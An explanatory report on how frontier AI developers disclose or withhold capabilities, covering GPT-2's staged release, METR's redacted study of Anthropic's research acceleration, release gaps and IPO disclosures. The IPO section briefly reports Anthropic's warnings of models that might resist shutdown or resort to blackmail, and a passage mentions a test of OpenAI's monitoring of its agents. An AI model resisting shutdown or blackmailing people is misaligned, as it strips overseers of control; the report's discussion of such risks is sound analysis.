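# Why AI developers and states conceal or advertise what their systems can do

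## What does it mean to conceal or advertise an AI capability?

An AI capability is something an AI system can do when someone uses it well, whether or not outsiders have access to the system. Frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are the few companies that train models at or near the highest capability yet reached. They usually learn what a new model can do before anyone else, and they choose how much to disclose, to whom and when. Governments that build or buy AI for military and intelligence work face a similar choice.

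A developer that shows off a strong model can use it to raise money, sell access and hire, and officials are more likely to listen to its views on policy. The same display can help rivals catch up, attract regulators and foreign spies, or frighten the public. Most developers therefore advertise some capabilities and conceal others. OpenAI announced its language model GPT-2 in 2019 but declined to release it, and Anthropic did much the same with a far stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, in April 2026. Concealment here means any choice to keep information from some audience, even for safety, and does not imply lying.

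### Five things a developer can reveal or hide

A modern AI model consists mainly of its weights, a very large set of numbers that training adjusts until the model performs well. Several separate pieces of information accompany the weights, and a developer can release one while withholding the rest.

A developer can keep a model's existence secret. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2023 press report in which an Anthropic employee claimed that the company had a model as capable as ChatGPT in May 2022, six months before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

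Developers usually express a system's level of capability as scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions or tasks. In 2025, OpenAI disclosed that it had a model able to reach gold-medal standard in the world's most prestigious mathematics competition, but did not release it. AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025) noted that the public would wait months for the model. Outsiders knew that it existed and roughly how good it was, but could not use it.

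A developer can also disclose or hide how fast its capabilities are improving. A regulator who knows today's level but not the rate may badly misjudge where the company will stand in six months. In November 2026 METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do, estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR needed about 11 weeks of the company's internal data and interviews with its staff to make this estimate, according to Boston 25 News' *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*.

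A competitor can most directly use information about how the developer built the model, including the architecture, the training data, the amount of computing power, and the order and manner of training. Knowing the method gives a rival a place to start, whereas a score alone shows only that something is possible.

The last thing a developer can disclose or withhold is the model's weights. Anyone with the weights and enough hardware can run and modify the model, and the developer cannot take them back. Publishing them makes a model "open weights" and also reveals its size and architecture, though not its training data. Many companies prefer hosted access, in which customers send requests to a model that stays on the developer's computers. This lets customers judge the capability for themselves while the weights remain private.

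### Who is listening

Developers speak to investors, customers, potential recruits, rival companies, regulators, security agencies, the general public and foreign states, and can seldom speak to only one of these audiences at a time. For example, OpenAI's announcement of GPT-2, *Better language models and their implications* (2019), included a table of scores, several of them above the previous records, which probably interested other researchers first. On the same page, which competitors could also read, OpenAI advised the public to be more sceptical of text found online, urged governments to monitor the spread of AI and told readers excited by such models that it was hiring.

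A developer can disclose a capability privately to a limited audience. In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) recommend that companies publish high-level summaries and give the sensitive details to regulators, or to trusted outside reviewers who have signed confidentiality agreements. They concede that this cannot remove every risk. A regulator who learns in confidence that a company's models work for long stretches without human supervision may still disapprove.

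### The forms that concealment and advertisement take

Silence is the simplest form of concealment, and the law often permits it. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, a 2026 paper, finds that companies must disclose information mainly when they release a system to outsiders, so they may have few disclosure duties for a model used only internally. California's SB 53 is a partial exception because it requires developers to submit quarterly summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. Charnock and colleagues point out, however, that the law does not specify which facts about internally used models the summaries must include.

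Delay conceals a capability temporarily. Redaction shows readers that something is missing, but not what it is. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* records that when METR examined part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, Anthropic showed it five passages cut from the public version and gave it a nonpublic supplement. Private briefings of this kind inform one audience but not the others. Anthropic also redacted METR's report of that November. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, explained that the details of what was speeding up its research were commercially sensitive and might show others how to go faster.

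Weak testing is harder to spot because a model's score depends on the tools, time and instructions that testers give it, so a weak test can produce a low score that is accurately reported. Stix and colleagues warn that failing to find a capability does not show that the model lacks it, and they suspect that developers may discover much of what their internal models can do by using them. Weak testing can also have an innocent cause. Charnock and colleagues describe two benchmarks relevant to AI research, RE-Bench and SWE-Bench Pro, as expensive and difficult to run reliably.

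Advertising is more familiar than concealment, and includes product launches, charts of benchmark scores and demonstrations. Developers can choose which results to demonstrate. OpenAI admitted in a footnote that it had hand-picked the GPT-2 samples it displayed, though it maintained that they were not too unrepresentative. More formal documents can be selective too. *When Life Gives You AI* (2026), a study of markets in which buyers cannot easily judge an AI product, observes that companies can curate the benchmarks and "model cards" they publish, and that sellers in general may delay bad news, bury it or make it hard to understand.

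Many developers now publish a system card with each major model, setting out test results, risks and safeguards. These cards run to hundreds of pages and can serve both safety and publicity. In September 2026, Anthropic used the card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 to claim the strongest overall cyber capabilities of any model it had released. The card also linked to a redacted risk report.

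A developer can advertise a model's capabilities while withholding the model from the public. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview described a large jump in ability, including finding and exploiting previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers. Anthropic cited this jump as its reason for not making the model generally available, and instead offered it to a limited set of partners for defensive security work. It was the first system card the company had published for a model without releasing that model generally.

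### What the audience can check

A few terms recur in any discussion of these choices.

Internal deployment is a developer's use of a model inside the company, especially for its own research, before or without public release. Anthropic gave its staff access to an early version of Mythos Preview on 24 February 2026, six weeks before it published the system card. Charnock and colleagues use a broader definition that also includes models the company sells to outsiders, if those models do sensitive work within the company. Internal deployment creates a release gap, the difference between the best model a developer uses internally and the best it offers to the public.

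A verifiable disclosure is one that the audience can check, so the sender can withhold it but cannot fake it. For instance, once OpenAI published the weights of the largest GPT-2 model, any competent researcher could rerun the tests.

Cheap talk is a claim that a speaker can make without giving anything up and that nobody can check. In early 2025, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company was confident it knew how to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI at least as able as people across most kinds of work. His statement is a fair example of cheap talk because outsiders could not test his confidence.

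A disclosure cost is the harm a party suffers because a rival, regulator or adversary uses information the party revealed. If a company reports how it divides its computing power, a competitor may infer well before release that a new model is in training, and respond.

The economics behind these terms dates from the early 1980s. *Verification Required* (2026) summarises it: cheap talk can lose all its information as the interests of speaker and listener diverge, but when claims are easy to verify, silence looks suspicious and the truth tends to come out, which economists call unraveling. AI disclosures often fall between these extremes, and where they fall depends on the audience. The public could not rerun the Mythos Preview tests, but the government organisations and other outside groups to which Anthropic gave the model could run their own. Even a score that its audience cannot check usually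 carries some risk for the company that publishes it, because later testers may contradict it.

### From open publication to withheld methods, 2019–2023

Developers still follow habits established with models that are long obsolete. Before 2019, AI researchers generally shared the models they trained. Howard (2019), in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2*, called the field "extremely open" in this respect and OpenAI's departure from the practice unusual.

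OpenAI predicted in its 2018 Charter that safety and security concerns would reduce its publishing. In February 2019 it disclosed that GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters (the individual numbers that make up the weights) and was trained on 8 million web pages. It withheld the dataset, the training code and the full model, citing the danger that people would use the model to generate fake news, impersonate others or automate abuse. It then adopted staged release, gradually publishing a family of models from the weakest to the strongest. According to *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019), it released the model with 124 million parameters in February, 355 million in May, 774 million in August and the full 1.5 billion in November. In the meantime, four research organisations studied misuse, bias and detection under special agreements.

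OpenAI found little sign of the feared abuse during the nine months of GPT-2's staged release. Its monitoring of public forums turned up talk of misuse but no direct misuse, although the company acknowledged that it could not see what skilled state-backed groups were doing. The delay also did not keep the capability exclusive, as students at two universities replicated GPT-2 independently and one group published its version. Solaiman and colleagues concluded that obscurity no longer worked as a strategy for a model whose design was already public. Staged releases could also fail more abruptly. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) reports that Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service in 2022, and the weights leaked 12 days later.

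In March 2023, OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gave no details of the model's architecture, size, hardware, training compute, dataset construction or training method, citing "the competitive landscape" as well as safety. The GPT-2 announcement had cited only misuse. OpenAI disclosed much more about GPT-4's capabilities. It published results for dozens of examinations, including a simulated bar exam on which GPT-4 scored around the top 10% of test takers, and included poor results, such as a competitive programming rating below the 5th percentile. *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (2026), a survey of the series, credits the report with setting a precedent for presenting scores, safety findings and limitations together. The report also set a precedent for describing a model's capabilities in detail while disclosing almost nothing about how it was made.

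### Motive and proof

These episodes also show how hard it is to infer a motive from an act. OpenAI said it withheld GPT-2 for safety, but Howard reported within days that many academic specialists in language processing saw no reason for it other than a wish for media attention. Withholding the model fit either explanation. In 2026, Gizmodo's *Anthropic's New Model Is So Scarily Powerful It Won't Be Released* recalled GPT-2 and reported the charge that talking up a model's dangers is a way to highlight its power. News of the model, Mythos, had leaked before the announcement. The article raised the possibility that the leak was deliberate, though a second and plainly embarrassing leak, this time of Anthropic's source code, made an accident seem likelier.

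An incentive to conceal is weak evidence that anyone has done so. Stix and colleagues argue that competition may lead companies to keep their best systems entirely to themselves, but acknowledge that the public evidence is limited. Their best-known case is GPT-4, which OpenAI had internally for six months before release. But safety testing also takes months, so the length of the delay alone doesn't show whether OpenAI was concealing the model or testing it.

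Better evidence comes from an acknowledged omission, as in the GPT-4 report, or from someone who has seen both the public and private versions of a document. In 2026, METR compared the risk report that Anthropic published in August with a private version and other internal data, and judged that the public one "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". That is strong evidence of a gap between what the company knew and what its readers could learn. It doesn't show how much of the gap came from commercial interest, caution or ordinary imprecision.

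The table lists what a developer may gain or lose with each audience. The size of these effects varies greatly from case to case.

| Audience | Disclosure of most interest | Possible gain | Possible cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investors | Level and rate of capability | Higher valuation, easier funding for chips and data centres | Expectations that the next model fails to meet; liability for false claims |
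| Customers | Level, shown on tasks like their own | Sales and long contracts | Buyers postpone purchases while they wait for a better model |
| Recruits | Level and method | Researchers come to work on the strongest systems | Employees who know the method may later join a rival |
| Rivals | Method, rate and weights | Prestige; some competitors may give up the chase | Copying, and a faster response from those who stay in |
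| Regulators | Level, safety tests and internal use | Trust, and a voice in drafting rules | Scrutiny, new duties or enforcement |
| Security agencies | Cyber and weapons-related capability | Contracts and help against espionage | Demands for secrecy or control |
| The public | Existence and level | Recognition; time for people to adapt | Alarm, and pressure for restrictions |
| Foreign states | All five, including what spies can obtain | Deterrence, if the developer's own government wants it | Theft, or a competing national programme |

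## How much do AI developers hold back today?

The most detailed public evidence comes from Anthropic. Between 12 August and 29 October 2026, METR staff examined Anthropic's internal data to estimate how much AI was speeding up the company's own research, and METR published its findings on 5 November. Most of what outsiders know about OpenAI's unreleased models comes from results OpenAI chose to announce.

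### METR's study of Anthropic

Anthropic gave METR benchmark scores for unreleased models, measures of training efficiency, figures on computing power and staffing, and internal surveys. METR also interviewed about 15 employees. The interviews excluded particularly sensitive topics, and Anthropic declined to provide relevant information in a few cases, according to METR's account, which the blogger thezvi quotes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR accepts no payment for its evaluations and depends on donations, although AI companies give it access to their models and credit for running them.

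Three of the models in the study were unknown to most outsiders. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists them as Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, codenames Anthropic supplied. Anthropic finished training Model 2 in July, Model 3 in August or September and Model 4 in September or October. METR also identified a much older model, labelled "Unreleased 2022". Its date fits the employee's claim that Anthropic had a rival to ChatGPT in May 2022, but the label alone does not show that the two were the same model.

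METR's main measurement used the AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which the company can score its internal models. *Over eight months of progress in two* explains that the original index, from the research organisation Epoch AI, combines many benchmarks into a single score so that general capability can be compared across models. METR found that since October 2025 the AECI scores of Anthropic's models had grown 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* quotes METR's plainer statement that the company made as much benchmark progress over the past year as it did between October 2023 and October 2025.

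Apart from that calculation, most of the METR staff who worked on the project judged from everything they had seen that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025. They said they would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times that rate, and there was some disagreement within the team.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI in research, though Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) notes that METR considered this share very uncertain. Employees estimated a much larger effect in informal Slack polls, where those with access to the company's strongest internal model reported being around 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. METR gave these answers little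 weight because employees had put little effort into them, and because a faster employee does not make the whole company faster by the same factor.

The 1.9 figure could be too high or too low. The AECI favours tasks whose answers are easy to check, so it may exaggerate improvement in messier work. Anthropic's growth between 2023 and 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make later growth look faster by comparison. But METR saw signs that some growth rates had recently risen further, and noted that the AECI had sometimes grown more slowly than the models' effects in the real world.

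Anthropic put the acceleration at 1.7 times in the system card for Claude Haiku 5.5, and METR said its own figure was higher because it included newer models that Anthropic had not released. According to thezvi, someone looking only at public models could still have argued that Anthropic made one large jump with Mythos and otherwise kept to its old pace. Including the internal models makes that argument hard to defend. A developer that withholds its newest models can therefore hide both how fast it is improving and how good its best system is. In this case the effect on the estimate was modest, since 1.7 is well within METR's interval.

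### What Anthropic removed

METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages. Their agreement let Anthropic redact any non-public information from the version METR published, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Some of that evidence concerned bottlenecks, such as shortages of data or computing power, that might slow progress. Readers learn that METR saw no major bottleneck likely to stop progress in the next 12 months, but they cannot examine the evidence for this. METR had little confidence in the conclusion, having changed its mind several times as it received more detailed information.

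METR kept the right to publish its overall conclusions about risk freely, describe the access it had received, and disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether findings depended on the missing material. It also printed a table of the important evidence, marking what it could and could not discuss. In its summary, which appears in German in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, METR adds that it could not describe some redactions clearly without revealing what they covered. It conceded that the public would have to rely on its judgement far more than was ideal. Full publication might not have settled the matter, however, because much of the hidden evidence could be interpreted in several ways and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to fit it together.

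Sam McCandlish gave two reasons for the redactions, commercial secrecy and the danger of helping others go faster. Both apply to the same information, since anything that helps a rival catch up also speeds up the field, so it is hard to tell from the redactions which reason mattered more. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduced his full statement, in which he argued that a faster field would worsen the risks that concerned METR. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, and called the decision a trade-off that Anthropic was still assessing.

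On the same day, METR published a separate review of the section on automated research in Anthropic's August risk report. The report ran to 186 pages and covered February to July 2026, according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic kept its rating of the risk from automated research at "low" but was less confident in it than before, partly because its models had outgrown the tests it used. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reported that the company also said AI had significantly sped up its research, but that it did not yet believe the work was going twice as fast as it would without AI.

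This statement and METR's figure of about two measure different things, so comparing them doesn't show that Anthropic misled its readers. Anthropic compared its research with the same research done without AI, whereas METR compared the growth of capabilities in October with growth in an earlier period. Anthropic also trained some of the relevant models after the risk report's cut-off. The stronger evidence is METR's judgement, after seeing the private version, that the public report understated the acceleration. KSL adds that Anthropic's redactions limited how far METR could go into detailed estimates, so readers cannot tell how large the understatement was.

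Anthropic became more forthcoming over the autumn. Its September system card for Claude Opus 5.5 gave a speedup of at least 1.5 times, and the Haiku card raised this to 1.7. But the company still hasn't published enough evidence for outsiders to judge easily whether it has crossed the threshold of "dramatic acceleration" in its Responsible Scaling Policy, its published rules for managing the risks of stronger models. Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher, read her colleagues' report alongside the policy and thought Anthropic had already crossed it. McCandlish promised that the company would publish its own analysis, including where it stood against the policy, but it has not yet done so.

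Anthropic has since agreed to narrower redaction rights for work separate from the study published in November. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reported on 15 October that six METR employees had received company hardware, office space and access to tools broadly comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk teams. They may publish assessments without prior approval. Anthropic may redact only limited categories, such as customer data, legally privileged information and certain details of model architecture, so it can still protect part of its method.

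### The release gap in months

METR's report charted the AECI scores of public and internal models, which allows a rough calculation of Anthropic's release gap. *If it's not safe for the public*, a post by Brinton on the forum LessWrong, compared the best internal model with the best public one on each day from late February 2026, when staff received an early Mythos Preview, to late September, when Model 4 appears on the chart. The gap averaged about 5 points. It rose to 5.4 when Brinton allowed for a period in which the public lost access to Claude Fable, and fell to 4.5 under another assumption.

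Dividing the gap by the points gained per year and multiplying by 12 converts it into months, which are easier to understand than index points. Epoch AI, in *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, estimated that the best score on its own index had grown by about 15 points a year since April 2024. At that rate, 5 points take 4 months. But Anthropic was apparently moving faster during 2026. If its earlier pace was also 15 points a year, METR's factor of 1.9 implies 28.5 points a year, and 5 points take about 2 months.

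| Average gap | At 15 points a year | At 28.5 points a year |
|---|---|---|
| 4.5 points | 3.6 months | 1.9 months |
| 5 points | 4.0 months | 2.1 months |
| 5.4 points | 4.3 months | 2.3 months |

On these assumptions, Anthropic's best publicly available model was roughly what the company's staff had two to four months earlier. That lag is shorter than the six months OpenAI kept GPT-4 to itself, though AI now progresses more in a month than it did in 2022.

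The conversion is rough, partly because the 15 points come from Epoch's public index and the gap comes from Anthropic's version, and a point may not mean the same on both. The average also hides large swings, because the gap jumps when staff receive a new model and shrinks when the company releases one. The chart dates each internal model from the day most employees could use it, so it leaves out any earlier use by a small team. The comparison also covers only Anthropic's products, and the gap between the models its staff used and the best model on sale from any company may have been smaller.

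Index scores also miss advantages that AI companies have even when their staff and customers use the same model. Peter Wildeford, whom thezvi quotes, pointed out that these companies can run their models with far more computing power than ordinary users can afford. His loose guess was about 10,000 times as much.

Only part of the gap is Anthropic's choice. According to *Beware delaying public deployment*, the US government placed export controls on Claude Fable, which delayed its release, and restricted the release of OpenAI's GPT-5.6. Anthropic did choose to withhold Mythos from the public, and had done so for four months when the essay appeared. The essay warns that such delays, even when well meant, could leave the public further behind the companies. Brinton would allow developers to use only publicly released models for their internal research.

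### OpenAI's unreleased mathematics models

OpenAI has been more willing to advertise some of its unreleased models. In July 2025, one of its experimental models reached gold-medal standard on that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, solving five of the six problems and scoring 35 points out of 42. OpenAI published the model's answers, which three former medallists graded, but said it would not release a model this capable for several months.

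Anyone with enough mathematics could check the proofs OpenAI published. It was harder to check how its model had produced them, including how long it took and how much computing power it used, and OpenAI asked its audience to trust it on those points.

OpenAI went much further on 6 October 2026, when it released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. The same model was behind OpenAI's claim a month earlier about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. Many manuscripts came with proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. OpenAI cautioned that results without such proofs could contain errors.

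A Lean proof is about as close as a developer can get to a verifiable disclosure without sharing the model. It establishes that the result is correct, regardless of who or what wrote it, and reveals very little about how OpenAI trained the system. But the evidence is selective, because a collection of finished proofs does not show how often the model failed. The manuscripts also cover a single field, so nobody could use them to work out a release gap like the one for Anthropic.

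### Transparency scores across the industry

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, from researchers at Stanford and other universities, covers more companies but measures something different. Its third edition, published in December 2025, scored 13 developers out of 100, with one point for each type of information a company disclosed about how it built its flagship model, what the model can do and how people use it. The average was about 40, down from 58 in 2024. IBM scored 95, Anthropic 46 and OpenAI 35, while xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney tied for last with 14.

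The researchers changed both the indicators and the list of companies between the two editions, so a harder test probably explains some of the fall. The breakdown of the 2025 scores is more useful here. Companies disclosed least about their training data, their training compute and what happens to their models after release. An index of flagship models can show how little developers reveal about how they made a product on sale, but it hardly applies to a system like Model 4.

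### Which information stays hidden

Developers are most open about how capable their models are. Both Anthropic and OpenAI publish scores when they release a model, and both have publicised the abilities of models they were not releasing. They disclose less consistently that a model exists. OpenAI announced its olympiad model almost at once, but "Unreleased 2022" appeared in METR's report about four years after Anthropic built it.

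Developers partly disclose how fast their systems are improving. Anthropic published estimates of its acceleration but redacted most of the evidence others could have used to test them. Developers disclose much less about their methods, although OpenAI has published some training figures. Anthropic and OpenAI also keep the weights of their strongest models private, but OpenAI released the weights of a separate family, gpt-oss, in 2025, and many Chinese developers publish theirs.

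The secrecy about methods is the finding most likely to apply beyond Anthropic and OpenAI, because the Transparency Index found it across much of the industry. The estimate of two to four months is a poor guide to other developers because it covers only seven months at one company. The gap may also have been unusually wide in that period, when Anthropic withheld Mythos for safety reasons and the government delayed another Anthropic model.

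Anthropic may also be unrepresentative, because it invited METR in, and a company that invites inspectors may have less to hide than one that does not. METR's list of publications up to 5 November 2026 includes no comparable study of research speed at any other developer. The nearest equivalent at OpenAI was a three-week exercise in which a METR employee and a colleague from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, looked for weaknesses in the company's monitoring of its own AI agents. The size of the release gap at Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI is still largely guesswork.

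## What does a developer gain by showing its best work?

A developer that shows its best work also informs its rivals, so it presumably expects something in return, whether money, customers, recruits or a chance to be heard by officials.

### Money from investors

AI companies commit to buying computing power years before the models trained on it can earn any money. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, put Anthropic's computing commitments at $895.4 billion. AI companies therefore need investors to believe in systems that do not exist yet, and a strong current model is their best evidence.

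To help pay for its computing commitments, Anthropic sold shares to the public. It filed a confidential draft with the US Securities and Exchange Commission on 1 June 2026, published the full document on 26 October and began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November. It sold 980 million shares at $83 each, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic valued at over $2 trillion in Nasdaq debut* (2026), and seven technology companies, including Nvidia and Google, bought another $26 billion of stock privately. The public sale raised $81.3 billion. CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) notes that this beat SpaceX's June record of $75 billion, but it is only about 9% of Anthropic's computing commitments.

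OpenAI has been seeking about $30 billion from private investors, and a source told Reuters that its pitch included faster growth since the launch of GPT-6 Astra, its strongest public model. TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027* (2026) reported that OpenAI wanted to finish raising the money before Anthropic listed. OpenAI is still private. Garfinkle's *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s IPO window has been pushed to 2027* (2026) reported in September that Altman called this an "ill-advised moment to go public". The company's president, Greg Brockman, has since said it should be ready in 2027.

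A developer's valuation also depends on its finances and the wider market, so showing more capability does not always raise it. The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026) reports that prospective buyers valued Anthropic at up to $2 trillion in early October, then cut this to between $1.4 trillion and $1.5 trillion after the company briefed them on its finances. Estimates fell again after 5 November, when the Nasdaq 100 index lost 6.4% and METR published its finding that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed. The market's fall makes it impossible to isolate any effect of METR's report, but the report clearly did not stop estimates from falling. At the end of its first day of trading, Anthropic was worth about $1.3 trillion, or $1.8 trillion including shares it had yet to issue.

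### What Anthropic told investors

A company that wants to sell shares to the American public must first file a registration statement, usually on Form S-1, which describes its business, finances and risks. The cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the company's purpose as developing advanced AI responsibly "for the long-term benefit of humanity". It also discloses that a single special share gives the founders 50.1% of the votes on most matters, so they could raise a record sum without giving up control.

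Anthropic devoted 93 of the 335 pages in its IPO filing to risk factors, compared with 38 of more than 250 in SpaceX's, according to Mint's *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that the company warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and of models that might resist shutdown or resort to blackmail. Anthropic also conceded that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic accident. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* notes a more practical admission that Anthropic makes judgement calls about which models are safe to release and cannot guarantee that it will recognise every capability it ought to restrict.

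Anthropic's filing describes recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design better AI systems with little or no human help, as both a plan and a risk. The blogger thezvi concluded that it is Anthropic's core business plan and that the company expects to lose to its rivals without it. In the risk factors, Anthropic warned that models built this way could pass hidden flaws to their successors, and that new models might arrive too quickly for it to test and safeguard them.

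Anthropic made the warning more specific when it amended the filing on 2 November, three days before METR published its study. 凤凰网's *Anthropic警示：AI递归自我改进近在眼前* (2026), a report on a Chinese news site, reproduces the new text. Anthropic disclosed that it had previously been slow to notice when its research sped up substantially, and that this could happen again. Based on internal measurements and its expectations for its next models, it said it might soon reach the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its Responsible Scaling Policy. It believed no existing model had crossed that threshold, but was still evaluating the data.

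An investor can read this passage as a warning that safeguards may fall behind, or as a promise that the product will soon improve faster. 凤凰网 notes that sceptics regard an S-1 as promotion as well as disclosure. But thezvi thought Anthropic had played the danger down, mentioning existential risk only briefly and trying to sound like a normal company. On that reading, the founders used fear to sell shares less than they could have, if they used it at all.

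### The legal price of a false claim

Securities law makes claims in an S-1 registration statement legally riskier than claims in a blog post. Under Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, people who buy the shares can sue if the registration statement misstated a material fact, or omitted one that the rules required or that readers needed to avoid being misled. They do not have to prove that the company meant to deceive them. Directors and underwriters can defend themselves by showing that they investigated with reasonable care, but the company cannot.

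A fact is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. The Supreme Court held in *Basic v. Levinson* (1988) that whether an event that may never happen is material depends on both its probability and its magnitude. A small chance of a catastrophe can therefore be material, which helps explain why Anthropic's lawyers would include such a risk.

Companies can still keep secrets, and Anthropic does not have to publish its training methods just because investors want to see them. Half-truths, which are accurate but mislead by leaving something out, are harder cases. In a 2021 case against Google's parent company, Alphabet, a federal appeals court held that a company can mislead investors by describing a risk as hypothetical when it has already happened. That ruling gave Anthropic a good reason to disclose that it had already missed an acceleration, not just that it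 might miss one.

OpenAI's private fundraising does not require a registration statement, but the main federal anti-fraud rule, Rule 10b-5, still applies. A plaintiff must show that the speaker knew the statement was misleading or was reckless about it. In 2024 two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, paid a combined $400,000 to settle SEC charges that they had overstated their use of AI. A penalty of that size would hardly affect a frontier developer, but a lawsuit by shareholders in an $81 billion offering might.

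These rules do more to discourage false boasts than needless warnings. A company that lists a danger gains some protection if the danger occurs and loses little if it does not. Jay Ritter, a finance professor who studies public offerings, told CBS News that long lists of risks are common. The number of pages is therefore weak evidence of what Anthropic believes. The admission about its own past is much stronger evidence, because it is specific, embarrassing and open to challenge in court.

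### Customers and the Mythos announcement

Businesses that build their software around an AI model find switching inconvenient, so they care which company will be ahead next year. A developer can persuade them to stay by announcing a model it is not yet selling. The announcement can also reach buyers who had never considered the developer's products.

When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, the public could not use the model, but it already had a price list and some of the world's largest companies as users. Anthropic gave access through Project Glasswing, a programme for finding and repairing security flaws in important software. The first partners included Apple, Microsoft, Google, JPMorgan Chase and the security company CrowdStrike. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free usage, after which participants would pay $25 per million tokens (fragments of words) sent to the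 model and $125 per million it produced, five times the price of Claude Opus 4.6.

On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to the programme, in sectors such as power, water and healthcare, according to *Anthropic’s Series H and Draft S-1 Point to a Bigger Shift*, a post on a personal blog (eido-askayo, 2026). Anthropic also warned that many other companies might have models of this class within 6 to 12 months. The warning was a reason to repair software quickly, and also an estimate of Anthropic's own lead.

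It is hard to tell how many sales the Mythos announcement produced. Anthropic's revenue rose from about $4.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026 to $11.6 billion in the second, when it announced the model. The Tribune's *Anthropics IPO filing reveals 1,300% revenue growth, USD 132.9 billion accumulated deficit* (2026) reports that the company credited rising demand for Claude, more business customers, and new products such as its programming tool, Claude Code. Growth then slowed to less than 50% in the third quarter. thezvi blamed this partly on customers' dislike of several Claude models then on sale and on the quality of OpenAI's Astra. Publicity for the unreleased Mythos evidently did not make up for these problems.

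### Are the warnings marketing?

Critics had made this charge long before Mythos. In November 2025, CBS News' *Anthropic CEO warns that without guardrails, AI could be on dangerous path* reported that some people in Silicon Valley accused Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, of exaggerating AI's risks to help his business. Amodei replied that his concerns were genuine, that people could already verify some of his claims, and that whether others proved true would depend on the future.

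Anthropic's timing has given critics more material. Its notice of the confidential filing on 1 June was only a few sentences long, because Rule 135 strictly limits what a company may say when it announces a planned share sale. It expanded Glasswing the next day. Two days after that, it published an essay on self-improving AI, which the Miami Herald thought hard to take at face value so soon after the filing. In the essay, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark disclosed that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company was adding to its software, and that its engineers were shipping about eight times as much code per quarter as before 2025, as Fortune (2026) reported. Those figures could support a high share price, but they could also support Favaro and Clark's view that the world should have the option of slowing or pausing AI development.

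Outside tests show that the abilities behind the Mythos announcement were real. The UK government's AI Security Institute tested Mythos Preview on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. The model completed the attack in three of ten attempts, and no earlier model had completed it. METR estimated that an early version had a 50% chance of completing software tasks that take a skilled person at least 16 hours, up from about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable, so its result is evidence of an improvement but not of its size.

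The danger to real organisations is less certain. The institute's simulated network had no active defenders, and its researchers did not claim that the model could break into a well-protected system. The security company AISLE found that small, cheap models, when given the relevant code, could spot some of the flaws Anthropic had showcased. Checking a selected piece of code is much easier than searching a whole operating system, but the result suggests that Mythos was less unusual at some parts of this work than the publicity implied.

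The strongest version of the charge is that Anthropic's warnings worked as advertising even if they were true. An accurate warning that a model can break into computers also gives security departments a reason to want it. The tests are therefore strong evidence against the claim that Anthropic made up the capability, but they barely bear on whether it profited from announcing it. The decision to withhold the model is better evidence that Anthropic was concerned, because it gave up ordinary sales for months, though scarcity may have offset some of the lost revenue.

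### Recruits

Researchers build their reputations on published work and can take those reputations to their next employer. Employers can therefore attract them with permission to publish as well as with salary. In *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?* (2004), the economist Scott Stern compared job offers made to the same biologists and found that employers that let scientists publish tended to offer lower salaries.

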